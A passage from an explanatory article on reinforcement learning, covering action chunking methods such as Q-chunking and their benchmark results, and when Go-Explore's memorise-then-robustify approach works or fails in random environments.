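Blocks also improve exploration. An agent that chooses every action separately tends to jitter around the same place, while a block can move a robot arm steadily in one direction. Early in training, Li and colleagues' robot arm paused less and reached more varied positions with blocks than without them. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also credits blocks with making exploration more consistent.

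Li and colleagues tested Q-chunking on 25 simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and solving puzzles. Agents first learned from recorded data, then practised for a million steps. By the end, Q-chunking had an average success rate of 86%, compared with 63% for the same method without blocks of actions and 67% for the best earlier method. Adding blocks to that earlier method lowered its success rate to 61%, so blocks alone didn't produce the gain. Q-chunking also keeps its blocks similar to those in the recorded data, which already contain sensible movements.

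On tasks with three cubes, performance improved as action blocks grew to 10 actions. Blocks of 25 sped up early learning but lowered the final success rate, and blocks of 50 never succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent either reacted too slowly or couldn't learn to predict such long blocks. They warn that the method may do badly where fast feedback is essential.

They also describe their value estimates as unbiased, but *Decoupled Q-Chunking* shows that this is true only if the actions in a block don't depend on what happened during the block. In a random environment, recordings of a person who reacted to events during the block break this condition.

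The paper's method uses different lengths for learning and acting. The agent estimates the value of long blocks of actions, but its policy chooses only the first part of a block, possibly a single action, before observing the environment again. This keeps the faster learning while losing less feedback. The method beat every baseline on six of the hardest environments in OGBench, which was also the source of Li and colleagues' 25 tasks.

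The benefits extend beyond robot arms. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) added blocks of 3 to 15 actions to contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach goals by learning which states tend to follow its actions. The average success rate rose by 93.1% across simulated movement and navigation tasks.

### When it is sound to memorise first

Go-Explore's original approach needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. One of its most practical demonstrations used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves, and robustification turned them into reliable policies in 99% of runs. Nobody tested these policies on a physical robot. Errors in the simulator could matter there, as they did for the SAC gait that was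 fast in simulation but barely moved the real robot.

The second phase must include the kinds of randomness the policy will face, and the sequence must remain useful when the agent follows it only approximately. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a busy highway. In a deterministic simulator, the search can find a perfectly timed dash between the cars and will select it over a longer route across a bridge, even though no policy could make the dash reliably in random traffic. They suggest using more sequences for robustification, including some that cross the bridge. Exploring with randomness from the start should also avoid the problem, because the agent would rarely survive the dash.

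In some games, no memorised sequence is worth making robust to randomness. Suppose the agent must guess 50 coin flips and sees each result only after guessing. If the simulator repeats the same flips, the search can eventually find a list that gets all 50 right. With real flips, backward training soon stalls. The agent matches the list's score half the time when it starts from the last flip, a quarter of the time from the last two, and 12.5% of the time from the last three. Salimans and Chen move the starting point further back only when the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time, so training gets no further. This failure shows that the list's score depended on luck.

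Finally, the test has to include randomness during play, because an agent like Salimans and Chen's can pass a test that varies only the start.
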